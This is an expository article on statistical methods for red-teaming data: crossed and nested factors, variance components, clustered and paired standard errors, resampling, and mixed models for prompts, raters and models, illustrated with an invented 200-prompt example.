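# Hierarchical statistical models for red-teaming data with crossed prompts, raters and models

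## Red-team results as a table of prompts, raters and models

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it produce harmful output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". People often use the term loosely for all AI testing, but researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue in *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* that red teaming is one phase of a longer process.

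Red teams traditionally gathered qualitative information about which attacks worked and where a system was weak. They now increasingly produce numbers, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The usual number is the attack success rate, the share of attacks whose responses a rater judges harmful, though what should count as success is disputed. A rater is the person or program that makes this judgment. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found the rate in 66 of them. In that review, 39 papers used trained classifiers, 35 used a language model as judge, 14 searched responses for stock phrases of refusal, and only 13 used people, with many papers combining several of these methods.

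Each rate summarizes a table of results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, presents red-team results in a table with a row for each model, a column for each attack prompt and entries of "safe" or "unsafe". A prompt is one input given to a model, known as an item in testing theory. Prompts are often grouped, for example by harm category or storyline, and each group is called a scenario.

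Each entry depends on which of many possible responses the model gave and which rater read it. The full table therefore has one cell for each combination of model, prompt, response and rater. Wan and colleagues built such a table. They used two attack methods to put 520 harmful requests to two models, collected 2,080 responses, and had eight automated raters score each one. This produced 16,640 yes/no verdicts, which most papers would reduce to a few percentages.

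### Crossed and nested factors

The factors of the table are models, prompts, scenarios and raters, and an analysis has to account for how they are combined. Two factors are crossed if every level of one appears with every level of the other. In *Nutri-Score and Nutrition Facts Panel through the Eyes of the Consumer*, a study of food labels, all the shoppers judged the same 20 products, so shoppers and products were crossed. Each score therefore resembles the other scores from the same shopper and the other scores for the same product.

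One factor is nested in another if each of its levels belongs to a single level of the other. In *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018) imagine a researcher who studies birds in five woodlands. No female moves to another woodland, so females are nested in woodlands. If the researcher returns to every woodland each year for five years, year is crossed with woodland, because every woodland is observed in every year. Real data are often neither nested nor fully crossed. In *Association between chronic diseases in childhood and subsequent educational achievement*, a Danish study of school tests, some pupils change schools, so pupils are not nested in schools, but no pupil attends every school either.

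In a red-team table, prompts are nested in scenarios, and responses are nested in pairs of model and prompt. Models are crossed with prompts if every model gets the same prompts. Whether every rater scores every response depends on the budget. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains two sets of adversarial conversations with a chatbot. In the smaller set, every rater scored all 350 conversations, which left 104 ratings per conversation after the removal of 19 careless raters. In the larger set, each of the 173 raters scored only some of the 990 conversations. Both sets have unusually many raters per conversation, since most such projects use three to five.

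The table's layout limits which effects an analysis can separate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) assembled one of the largest crossed tables so far, with up to 192 models, 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks, and one response for each pair. Models and prompts are crossed, but raters are not, because each benchmark's responses went only to its prescribed judge. Low safety scores on a benchmark could therefore come from a strict judge or from prompts that easily elicit unsafe responses, and no analysis of the table alone could separate the two.

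### Fixed and random effects

Harrison and colleagues contrast a plant experiment at three chosen temperatures with a field survey of five groups of animals. Anyone repeating the experiment would use the same three temperatures, so temperature is a fixed effect, a factor whose particular levels are of interest. Someone repeating the survey could just as well choose five other groups, so group is a random effect, a factor whose levels the analyst treats as draws from a distribution.

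Treating a factor as random assumes exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results the analyst knows nothing that distinguishes one group from another. This allows partial pooling, in which each group's estimate also uses data from the other groups, especially when the group has little data of its own. Treating factors as random also yields variance components, each of which is the part of the total variation due to one factor or combination of factors.

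Statisticians define fixed and random effects in different ways. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, listed five conflicting definitions. Under one of them, a factor can change from fixed to random when the goal of the analysis changes, even if the data do not. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the effect of this choice with simulated data in which three AI models score 120 short texts. A coefficient between 0 and 1 gives the share of variation in the average scores that reflects differences between the texts. For the same ratings, it is 0.93 if the three models stand for any capable AI rater, and 0.98 if they are the only raters of interest. The higher figure is legitimate, but it supports only a claim about those three raters.

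A regression with both fixed and random effects is a mixed model, and with a yes/no outcome it is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Such models usually work with the log-odds, or logit, of a probability p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% have logits of −2.2, 0 and 2.2. Prompt and rater effects can add up on this scale without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) uses this scale for human ratings of chatbot answers, with crossed random effects for statement and rater.

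### Two rates behind one percentage

An estimand is the exact quantity an evaluator wants to estimate. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) adapted the idea from clinical trial guidelines. Their framework requires evaluators to specify the measurement, the population it refers to, how to collect the data (including how to handle missing or inconsistent labels) and how to summarize the results. They complain that too many evaluators compute a benchmark score without specifying what it estimates.

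Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. The comparison is certainly true of those patients, but a doctor who calls the new treatment better is making an inference about other patients.

For red teaming, let p be the probability that a given prompt draws a response which a rater marks harmful. There are then two natural estimands:

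- The tested-set rate is the average of p over exactly the prompts in the test, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.
- The population rate is the average of p over the wider set of prompts that the test stands for, with each kind of prompt weighted by its share of that set.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction under the names benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Similarly, the score on a 20-word spelling test shows how well pupils learned the list if they had those words as homework, but estimates how well they spell in general if the teacher picked the words from a dictionary.

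Suppose now that a developer publishes an attack success rate of 10% on 200 prompts. Ten percent may be the best estimate of both rates, and the published figure gives no hint of which one the developer means. The uncertainty is another matter. Take a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt, and a rater that applies a fixed word list. A repeat of the test would give 10% again, so the tested-set rate has no sampling error at all. The population rate is still uncertain, because another 200 prompts of the same kind might have given 7% or 14%. (Real systems are less tidy: Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the randomness of their models' output to zero and still had to allow for models that did not exactly reproduce their own responses.)

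The same choice applies to raters. A harm rate can refer to the judgment of one particular panel or of everyone who might have served on it.

### An illustrative test

The later arguments use an invented example in which a red team tests one model with 20 scenarios of 10 prompts each. The model gives one response to each of the 200 prompts, and the same five raters score every response. Of the 1,000 ratings, 100 are "harmful", so the harm rate is 10%.

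A yes/no rating with a 10% chance of "harmful" has a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090. In the example this total splits into five components, on the probability scale:

| Source of variation | Variance | Separate draws in the test | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.008 | 20 | Some scenarios draw more harm than others |
| Prompt within scenario | 0.022 | 200 | Some prompts work better than others in their scenario |
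| Response | 0.030 | 200 | The same prompt can draw a harmful response once and a refusal the next time |
| Rater | 0.004 | 5 | Some raters are stricter overall |
| Remaining rating variation | 0.026 | 1,000 | Raters differ over particular responses, or are inconsistent |
| Total | 0.090 | | |

The square root of a variance component is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the harm rate. For raters it is about 0.06, so a typical rater's overall harm rate is about six percentage points from the average. For scenarios it is about nine points.

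The example takes all five numbers as known. With only one response per prompt, the red team could not have estimated them all from its own table, because a prompt that tends to draw harmful responses looks the same as one that happened to draw one this time. Separating 0.022 from 0.030 requires repeated responses to the same prompt. Including several models in one table would add more components. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook, lists seven for models, prompts and raters alone: one for each factor, one for each pair of factors and one for all three together.

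The components also determine how strongly the ratings depend on one another. Two raters who read the same response share its scenario, its prompt and the response itself, which together account for 0.060 of the variance. If one of them marks it harmful, the chance that the other does too is (0.10² + 0.060)/0.10, or 70%, compared with 10% for unrelated ratings. When different raters read responses to two different prompts from the same scenario, the chance is still 18%.

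The simplest margin of error ignores all of this and treats the 1,000 ratings as independent. With 10% of the ratings "harmful", this gives a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000) = 0.0095 and a 95% interval from 8.1% to 11.9%.

This naive standard error is wrong for both the tested-set rate and the population rate. The formula divides the whole variance by 1,000, but only the last component in the table has 1,000 separate draws. It would suit a test, unlike this one, in which every rating came from a new rater reading a new response to a new prompt from a new scenario. For the tested-set rate, it counts differences between prompts as error, although a repeat would use the same prompts, and it treats 200 responses as 1,000. For the population rate, it treats 20 scenarios as 1,000. Doubling the panel to ten raters would cut the naive standard error by almost a third, even with no new responses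 from the model.

*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) compares bias scores across six languages, using the same prompts in each. Treating those repeated measurements as independent would have inflated the false positive rate, so the researchers fitted a mixed model with a random effect for prompt. A common, simpler fix is to use clustered standard errors, which allow results within a group of related prompts to be correlated. Clustering by scenario would account for the prompts and responses in the example, but not for differences in strictness between the five raters, who are the same in every scenario.

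Researchers take four positions on how to analyse such a table. Some treat the prompts as a fixed set whose harm rate matters in itself, which requires no assumptions about unwritten prompts. Others, including Keller and colleagues, treat prompts, and by extension raters and scenarios, as samples from a larger population and use mixed models to estimate the harm rate in that population. Users of item response theory, such as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, estimate how hard each prompt is and how sharply it distinguishes between models, and place the models on a scale of latent ability. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are not comparable without clear definitions of the attacks and of success, however refined the statistics.

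## The case for treating the prompts as a fixed set

The simplest analysis of a red-team test averages the ratings and uses no random effects. Its defenders can treat the prompts as a fixed set and report the rate for those prompts alone.

Sometimes the test set is the agreed standard. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 private prompts per language. The same ensemble of automated raters scores every system. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that a system's grade depends on how its number of violating responses compares with those of several reference models. A buyer who wants to know which of two systems did better on this test doesn't need to model how they would do on other prompts. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that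 in July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation program that also offers common data, metrics and scoring.

An average also needs few assumptions. It estimates the rate of harm on the tested prompts no matter how unevenly harm is spread across them. Random-effects models need more assumptions. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, object that the usual ones assume constant variance and equal correlation between all members of a group. These models can also be hard to fit when each rater has scored different responses.

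Anyone with the list of verdicts can recompute an average in a spreadsheet, even if the prompts are private. A regression is harder to check, and it gives the analyst more choices: which factors to treat as random, which interactions to include, and what to do if the fit fails. A developer could try several versions and publish the most flattering one.

The evidence for this last danger is indirect. According to a re-evaluation cited in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), malicious researchers could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects in research that used language models to label data, by choosing a suitable model and prompt for the labelling. But these are choices about the rater, and an analyst who reports a simple average is just as free to make them. A standard removes them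 only if it fixes the raters along with the prompts, as AILuminate does.

### The fixed-set calculation

Suppose that the 20 scenarios, 200 prompts and five raters in the illustrative test are all fixed. A repeat of the test would then differ only in the model's responses and in how the raters score them. The variance components for scenario, prompt and rater drop out, which leaves 0.030 for responses, with 200 draws, and 0.026 for the remaining rating variation, with 1,000 draws:

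SE = √(0.030/200 + 0.026/1,000) = 0.013

The harm rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of 7.4% to 12.6%. Although this interval addresses the narrowest question one could ask of the data, it is wider than the naive interval of 8.1% to 11.9%, which treats the 200 responses as if they were 1,000.

If the red team ran the test many times with the same prompts, the same five raters and the same version of the model, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the tested-set rate as those raters judge it. This coverage does not extend to other prompts in the same scenarios, scenarios the red team did not think of, a different panel, or attackers who keep rewriting a prompt until it works.

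To compute this standard error from its own data, the red team needs K responses to each prompt, with K at least 2. It averages the five ratings of each response, calculates the variance vᵢ of the K response scores for prompt i, and combines them over the n prompts:

SE = (1/n) √(Σᵢ vᵢ/K)

When the whole test is run K times, estimating the variance from the spread of the K overall averages wastes a lot of information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows this in a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, where that estimate was about 500 times as variable as the one from question-level results.

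### Readers generalise anyway

The main objection is that hardly anyone cares about the tested-set rate. Wang accepts that if people care only about the specific questions, only the randomness of the model's answers matters, but finds few such tests. One is a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those questions. On most evaluations people care about an underlying ability, so the randomness in which questions are chosen matters too.

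Even official tests seem intended to measure behavior beyond their own prompts. MLCommons hides its test prompts so that developers do not overfit their systems to them, and NIST withholds its test data from developers because training on such data inflates scores. If only the rate on the tested prompts mattered, a developer could solve the problem by training a model to refuse those 12,000 prompts and nothing else. Readers will also take a published harm rate of 10% as a statement about the model, even if a footnote limits it to the tested prompts.

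Defenders of averages reasonably reply that an evaluator who wants to generalise should say so and cluster the standard errors. This changes the standard error but not the average. An evaluator can therefore reject mixed models without being limited to the rate on the tested prompts. Keller and colleagues found that simple averages give valid intervals for the population rate, and that mixed models give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

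### Miller's toolkit

Much current advice on error bars for AI evaluations goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended reporting a standard error with every average, clustering it when questions come in related groups, collecting several answers per question, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how many questions a comparison needs.

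The paper supposes that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, and it does not defend the rate on the tested questions as the quantity of interest. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) states more directly that the object of interest is the average over all possible questions rather than the average over the observed ones.

**The mean over prompts.** First average all the ratings for each prompt, so that each prompt i has one score sᵢ. The overall harm rate s̄ is the mean of these scores, and its standard error is

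SE = √(Var(s)/n), where Var(s) = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²/(n − 1)

In the example, the variance of the prompt scores is about 0.008 + 0.022 + 0.030 + 0.026/5 = 0.065, which gives a standard error of 0.018. Averaging over raters first almost doubles the standard error from the naive figure of 0.0095. The formula relies on the normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this can fail in small tests.

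**Clustered standard errors.** The formula above assumes independent prompts. If prompts come in groups, such as scenarios, Miller adds a term for every pair of prompts i and j in the same group c:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

If two prompts in a scenario both score above the average, or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a scenario are unrelated, these products roughly cancel out.

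Suppose that one rater marks 20 of the 200 responses harmful, and that all 20 are in five of the scenarios, four in each. The unclustered standard error is 0.021, and it would be the same however the 20 were spread over the scenarios. The clustered standard error depends on the total deviation within each scenario. At the average rate, a scenario would have one harmful response, so five scenarios are 3 above and fifteen are 1 below. The squares of these deviations add up to 5 × 9 + 15 × 1 = 60, so the clustered standard error is √60/200, or 0.039.

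Miller applied both formulas to Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | How questions are grouped | Clustered SE | Unclustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several questions about one passage | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Several questions about one passage | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

The ratio of 3.05 means that the 9,622 questions in DROP provide only as much information as about 1,000 independent questions. RACE-H also groups its questions by passage, but clustering hardly matters there, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without the data.

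*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the effect by drawing many different tests from one pool of mathematics problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but it contained the pool's true score in 99% of draws with 100 templates and 51% with 10.

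Whether to cluster depends on how the prompts were chosen. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that sampling calls for clustering if the researcher first drew some clusters from a larger population and then drew units within them. If the 20 scenarios in the example stand for many others, the standard error with the raters fixed is

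√(0.008/20 + 0.022/200 + 0.030/200 + 0.026/1,000) = 0.026

and the interval runs from 4.9% to 15.1%. But the 20 scenarios might instead be the complete list of uses that a developer prohibits. Then only the prompts within them are a sample, the first term disappears, and the standard error is 0.017.

Asking the model each prompt K times divides the variance from its randomness by K. How much this helps depends on the estimand. With four responses per prompt in the example, all rated by the same panel, the fixed-set standard error falls by half, from 0.013 to 0.007. The standard error for a population of scenarios falls only from 0.026 to 0.024, because more responses to the same prompts give no information about other scenarios or prompts. Miller advises against trying to reduce noise without collecting more responses by lowering the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls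 how random its output is. Lowering it can change the behaviour being tested and can also increase the differences between questions.

Later work has adopted much of this advice. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits Miller on error bars and treats all paraphrases of one question as a single cluster. But the advice is not yet common practice. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which ran any statistical test.

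### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Red teams often want to know whether one model is safer than another. If both models received the same prompts, Miller recommends subtracting their scores prompt by prompt and computing the standard error of the differences. For models A and B,

SE_paired = √((Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B))/n)

The covariance is positive if the prompts that elicit harmful responses from one model tend to elicit them from the other. Subtracting it then lowers the variance. An unpaired comparison leaves this term out.

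For example, let one rater mark 20 of model A's 200 responses harmful and 30 of model B's, so that the rates are 10% and 15%. Suppose that 14 prompts drew harm from both models. The variances are about 0.090 and 0.1275, and the covariance is 14/200 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.055. Without the covariance term, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 percentage points, and the interval runs from −1.5 to 11.5 points. With it, the standard error is 2.3 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 9.5. The same 400 responses now show a difference that the unpaired analysis would have missed. (If the prompts are grouped, the clustered formula applies to the differences in the same way.)

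The gain from pairing can be large. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) re-analysed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired analysis would typically need 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Wang combined pairing with repeated answers on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, and reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

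These figures come from tests of ability, and Wang says that the pattern still needs testing on other kinds of evaluation. Two models with different safety training might well fail on different prompts, and pairing would then help less. Clustering also still matters when the data are paired. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of a 12,032-question benchmark. Four were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after clustering by subject.

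Pairing narrows the interval only for an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the tested prompts. The covariance term removes variation due to the choice of prompts, but the tested-set rate doesn't include that variation. As Kotawala points out, the gap between two models on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. If the models' answers vary by chance, some uncertainty remains, but this variation is unrelated between models, so there is no covariance to subtract.

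### Raters who score every scenario

Clustering by scenario misses differences in strictness between raters who score every scenario, because a strict panel raises the harm rate in all 20 scenarios. If the five raters in the example represent a wider pool, clustering by scenario omits a variance of 0.004/5 = 0.0008, which is more than the 0.0007 it captures.

Adding prompts would not reduce the variance from the choice of judge, which is why naive intervals in Messing's simulations missed the true value more often as the number of items grew. If the panel of judges is fixed, however, the interval should not include this variance. Messing's method allows for new judges, so its 95% intervals were too wide for a fixed panel, covering the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

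Two-way clustering deals with both factors at once. In the version of Cameron and colleagues, the analyst computes three clustered variances for the same average: one with ratings grouped by scenario, one with ratings grouped by rater, and one with ratings grouped by each combination of scenario and rater. The final variance is

V = V_scenario + V_rater − V_scenario×rater

The subtraction is necessary because two ratings that share both a scenario and a rater would otherwise count twice.

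The method needs many clusters in both dimensions, and five raters are few. The formula can also produce a negative variance. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, found that two-way intervals often perform poorly in limited samples. They suggest computing the two-way standard error and both one-way standard errors by leaving out one cluster at a time, then using the largest of the three. They also follow the convention of basing the interval's multiplier on the dimension with fewer clusters, which for five raters raises it from 1.96 to 2.78. According to *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024), when the population is finite, the two-way formula can understate the variance, whereas one-way clustering usually overstates it.

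Resampling is another way to avoid a random-effects model. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) studies a method that resamples rows and columns separately. In the example, a computer would draw 20 scenarios from the 20 with replacement, so some would repeat and others would be left out. It would draw five raters from the five in the same way, keep the ratings that the drawn raters gave to the drawn scenarios, and compute the harm rate. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of these rates estimates the standard error.

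No resampling method is exact for crossed data, but Owen showed that crossed resampling overstates the variance only slightly in large tables, even if many cells are empty. Resampling individual ratings can severely understate the variance. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied crossed resampling to evaluators and prompts, with 20,000 repetitions.

Resampling cannot make up for a tiny panel either. Qiu tested it on sets of 40 programming tasks, resampling the software projects that the tasks came from. With two projects, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score in 53% of cases, and with one project they never did. Qiu obtained coverage of 94% to 95% by taking the variation between projects from earlier results on the same benchmark. A red team with five raters could take an estimate of rater variance from a larger study, if one exists for comparable raters and instructions.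 Otherwise it can recruit more raters, or treat the panel as fixed and report the harm rate as those five people judge it.

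## The case for treating prompts, raters and scenarios as samples

The argument for treating test material as a sample comes from experimental psychology. Suppose 50 people see ten nouns and ten verbs on a screen and press a button as soon as they recognise each word. On average, they take 30 milliseconds longer to recognise the verbs. A traditional analysis would compute each person's averages for nouns and verbs and test whether the gap is consistent from person to person. But if two of the ten verbs are rare, almost everyone will be slower on the verbs. Testing another 50 people with the same words would make the gap look more certain, even though those two verbs would still be causing it.

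Herbert Clark made this argument about words in 1973 and called the mistake of treating them as fixed the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises his point that words have idiosyncrasies, just as people do, and that an analysis must allow for both. The traditional analysis treats people as random and words as fixed. If a study uses 20 words, the result may hold for new people who read those words, but the analysis provides no basis for extending it to new words.

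Clark proposed a single test statistic that allowed for variation across both people and words. Many psychologists thought it too cautious and instead ran a separate test for each, trusting a result if both were significant. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found in simulations that either test alone could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended in extreme cases.

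Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, replaced the separate tests with one model that has crossed random effects for people and words. In their invented example, people react to a word that follows another word after a short or long gap. To account for one person's reaction time of 475 milliseconds, the model starts with 522 for the average person and word after a long gap. It subtracts 19 because this gap was short, 26 because this person is fast, and 28 because the word is easy. It then adds 11 because the short gap helps this person less than most, and 15 for unexplained noise.

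The adjustments of −26 and −28 are random intercepts, which shift the starting level for one person or one word. The +11 is a random slope, which lets the effect of a condition (here the short gap) differ between people. A new person and a new word would have different adjustments, so the analyst mainly wants to know how widely the adjustments vary.

Baayen and colleagues then simulated 1,000 experiments with 20 people, 40 words and no real effect. At the 5% level, the test across people alone gave a false positive in 24% of them, compared with 5.5% for the crossed model. When they deleted a fifth of the data at random, the crossed model's error rate was 5.2%, which is encouraging for red-team tables with empty cells.

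### From words to prompts

Baayen and colleagues argue that the words and sentences in an experiment have to be a sample, because a language allows far too many combinations to list. Prompts are made of sentences, so the same argument applies to them. A red team that sends the same 200 prompts to a model 100 times each still has a sample of only 200 prompts, just as a psychologist who recruits more readers for the same 20 words still has a sample of only 20 words.

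Raters and scenarios are samples too. Another panel would have set a different threshold for harm, and another team would have written different scenarios. If a developer wants to predict how a model will behave in use, the uncertainty should cover everything that will be different there. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *we go to war with the data we have* (2012), frames such problems as predicting case J + 1 from J observed cases, with 52 buildings as its example, and recommends a hierarchical model. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a random intercept for each day likewise lets defence testers generalise beyond the few days on which they observed a system.

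R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* extends Clark's point to faces, voices, pictures and logic problems, but adds that treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error and that some cases are debatable. The fixed analysis can be right for an official test with a fixed list of prompts. A separate difficulty is that calling prompts random does not make them a random sample of anything.

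### A mixed model for a red-team table

Suppose that several models receive the same prompts and the same raters score all the responses. Let y be 1 if rater j marks model m's response to prompt i as harmful, and 0 otherwise. A logistic mixed model for this table is

logit P(y = 1) = β_m + s_c + p_i + r_j + a_im + b_ij

where c is the scenario that contains prompt i.

| Term | Effect | What it represents |
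|---|---|---|
| β_m | Fixed | Model m's general tendency to give harmful responses |
| s_c | Random | How much harm scenario c draws from all the models |
| p_i | Random | How well prompt i works compared with others in its scenario |
| r_j | Random | How strict rater j is overall |
| a_im | Random | How much better or worse prompt i works on model m than on other models |
| b_ij | Random | How much stricter rater j is about prompt i than about other prompts |

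The models are fixed effects because a repeat of the test would use the same ones. Each random term follows a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance, so five variances describe hundreds or thousands of individual effects.

For example, suppose β_m is −3, a harm probability of about 5%. The scenario adds 1 to the logit, and the prompt, the rater and the match between prompt and model each add 0.5. The rater is more lenient than usual about this prompt, which subtracts 0.5. The logit is then −1, and the harm probability is 27%.

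Baayen and colleagues write such models in a compact R notation. The right-hand side of this one would be `model + (1|scenario) + (1|prompt) + (1|rater) + (1|prompt:model) + (1|prompt:rater)`, where each bracketed term adds a random intercept. Psychologists were fitting crossed models to yes/no outcomes at about the same time, as in *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008).

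Some tables have too few ratings to estimate every term. Barr and colleagues point out that a cluster needs more than one observation, or its effect is indistinguishable from noise. If the panel scores only one model and reads one response to each prompt, there is a single rating for each pair of prompt and rater, so the analyst must drop b_ij. If the panel scores several models but reads only one response from each model to a prompt, the analyst can keep a_im, but it will also include the chance variation in that particular response.

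### The example with everything random

In the illustrative test, the red team wants to generalise to new scenarios, prompts and raters. Every variance component from the earlier table now counts, each divided by its number of separate draws:

SE = √(0.008/20 + 0.022/200 + 0.030/200 + 0.004/5 + 0.026/1,000) = 0.039

The 95% interval for the 10% harm rate is 2.4% to 17.6%. Treating only the raters as fixed removes the term 0.004/5 and gives the earlier standard error of 0.026 and interval of 4.9% to 15.1%.

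More than half of the variance in the fully random version comes from having only five raters. A developer could honestly publish either interval, but should not publish the narrower one alongside a claim about what the public would find harmful.

A red team that estimated the rater variance from its own five raters would know it only roughly, so it would need an even wider interval.

### Partial pooling

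The model also improves the estimates for individual scenarios. Suppose one of the 20 scenarios has an observed harm rate of 30%, three times the average. The excess is probably partly real and partly luck in which ten prompts the team wrote and which responses it got. Luck is especially likely to have raised the highest of 20 rates.

Partial pooling moves the scenario's estimate towards the overall rate by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. On the probability scale, the weight on the scenario's own data is

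w = σ²/(σ² + v)

where σ² is the variance between scenarios and v is the error variance of this scenario's average. In the example, with the panel fixed, σ² is 0.008 and v is (0.022 + 0.030)/10 + 0.026/50 = 0.0057. This makes w 0.58, so the pooled estimate is 10% + 0.58 × 20%, or about 22%. If the scenario had 40 prompts instead of ten, w would rise to 0.85 and the estimate to 27%.

Pooling a scenario's estimate towards the overall average is likely to help if the scenarios are exchangeable. But if the team knew in advance that a scenario was different, for instance because it used a newly discovered attack, pooling would make a real weakness look less serious. Adding a fixed effect for the type of attack addresses this by pulling the scenario's estimate towards those of other scenarios of the same type.

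### Fitting the model

One way to fit a mixed model is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. It tends to underestimate variance components because it measures variation around estimated averages as if they were known exactly. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects an ordinary sample variance. REML is the standard choice for numerical outcomes such as reaction times or average harm scores.

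Models of yes/no ratings are harder to fit because computing the likelihood means averaging over all possible values of every random effect, and this integral has no exact formula. The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the function inside the integral and replaces the function with a normal curve around that peak. It is fast and works well when each prompt has many ratings. With few ratings per prompt or very few harmful ratings, the function can be lopsided and the approximation can be poor.

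Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this shortcut. The analyst first gives each parameter a prior distribution, which describes which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. A program then steps through combinations of parameter values, forming a chain that visits each region in proportion to its probability given the priors and the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends running four chains, discarding the first 2,000 steps of each, and checking that the chains agree before using the results.

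MCMC intervals also reflect uncertainty about the variances, which Baayen and colleagues found matters in small experiments. With eight people and eight words, a test that ignored this uncertainty gave 8.8% false positives at the 5% level, while MCMC gave 3.2%.

Maximum likelihood and MCMC often agree when there is a moderate amount of data. In *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, Kuhn and Couch (2025) analysed 25 programming questions that three language models each answered three times. Claude 4 Sonnet was ahead of GPT 4.1 on the logit scale by 0.548 according to maximum likelihood and by 0.552 according to MCMC, with almost the same interval. The MCMC results also let them give a 92.3% probability that Claude was better, which they find easier to explain than a confidence interval. They describe Miller's paper on error bars as "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because mixed models already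 handle nearly all variations of the problem.

### Comparing two models

For two models A and B, subtract one version of the equation from the other. On any given prompt, as judged by any given rater, the difference in logits is

β_A − β_B + a_iA − a_iB

The scenario, the prompt's general strength and the rater's strictness all cancel when we compare the two models, because both faced the same ones. This leaves the average gap between the models and the prompt-by-model term. A few prompts would be enough to establish the gap if every prompt favoured model A by the same amount, but if some prompts break only A and others break only B, the red team needs many to learn which model is safer overall. We therefore judge the average gap against how much the gap varies from prompt to prompt. Psychologists used the same rule in older analyses of variance, dividing the variation due to a treatment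 by the variation in how individuals responded to it.

Suppose the red team in the example puts its 200 prompts to a second model with the same variance components. Of the prompt variance of 0.022, let 0.012 reflect prompts that work on both models and 0.010 reflect prompts that work better on one of them. Assume for now that scenarios and raters affect both models equally, and that the remaining variation is unrelated between models. The standard error of the difference between the two harm rates is then

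√(2 × (0.010/200 + 0.030/200 + 0.026/1,000)) = 0.021

This is much less than the 0.039 for each model's own rate, so the team can know fairly well which model is safer without knowing either harm rate precisely. But extra responses and raters shrink only the last two terms. Even an unlimited number of both would leave a standard error of √(2 × 0.010/200), or 0.010, which only new prompts could reduce.

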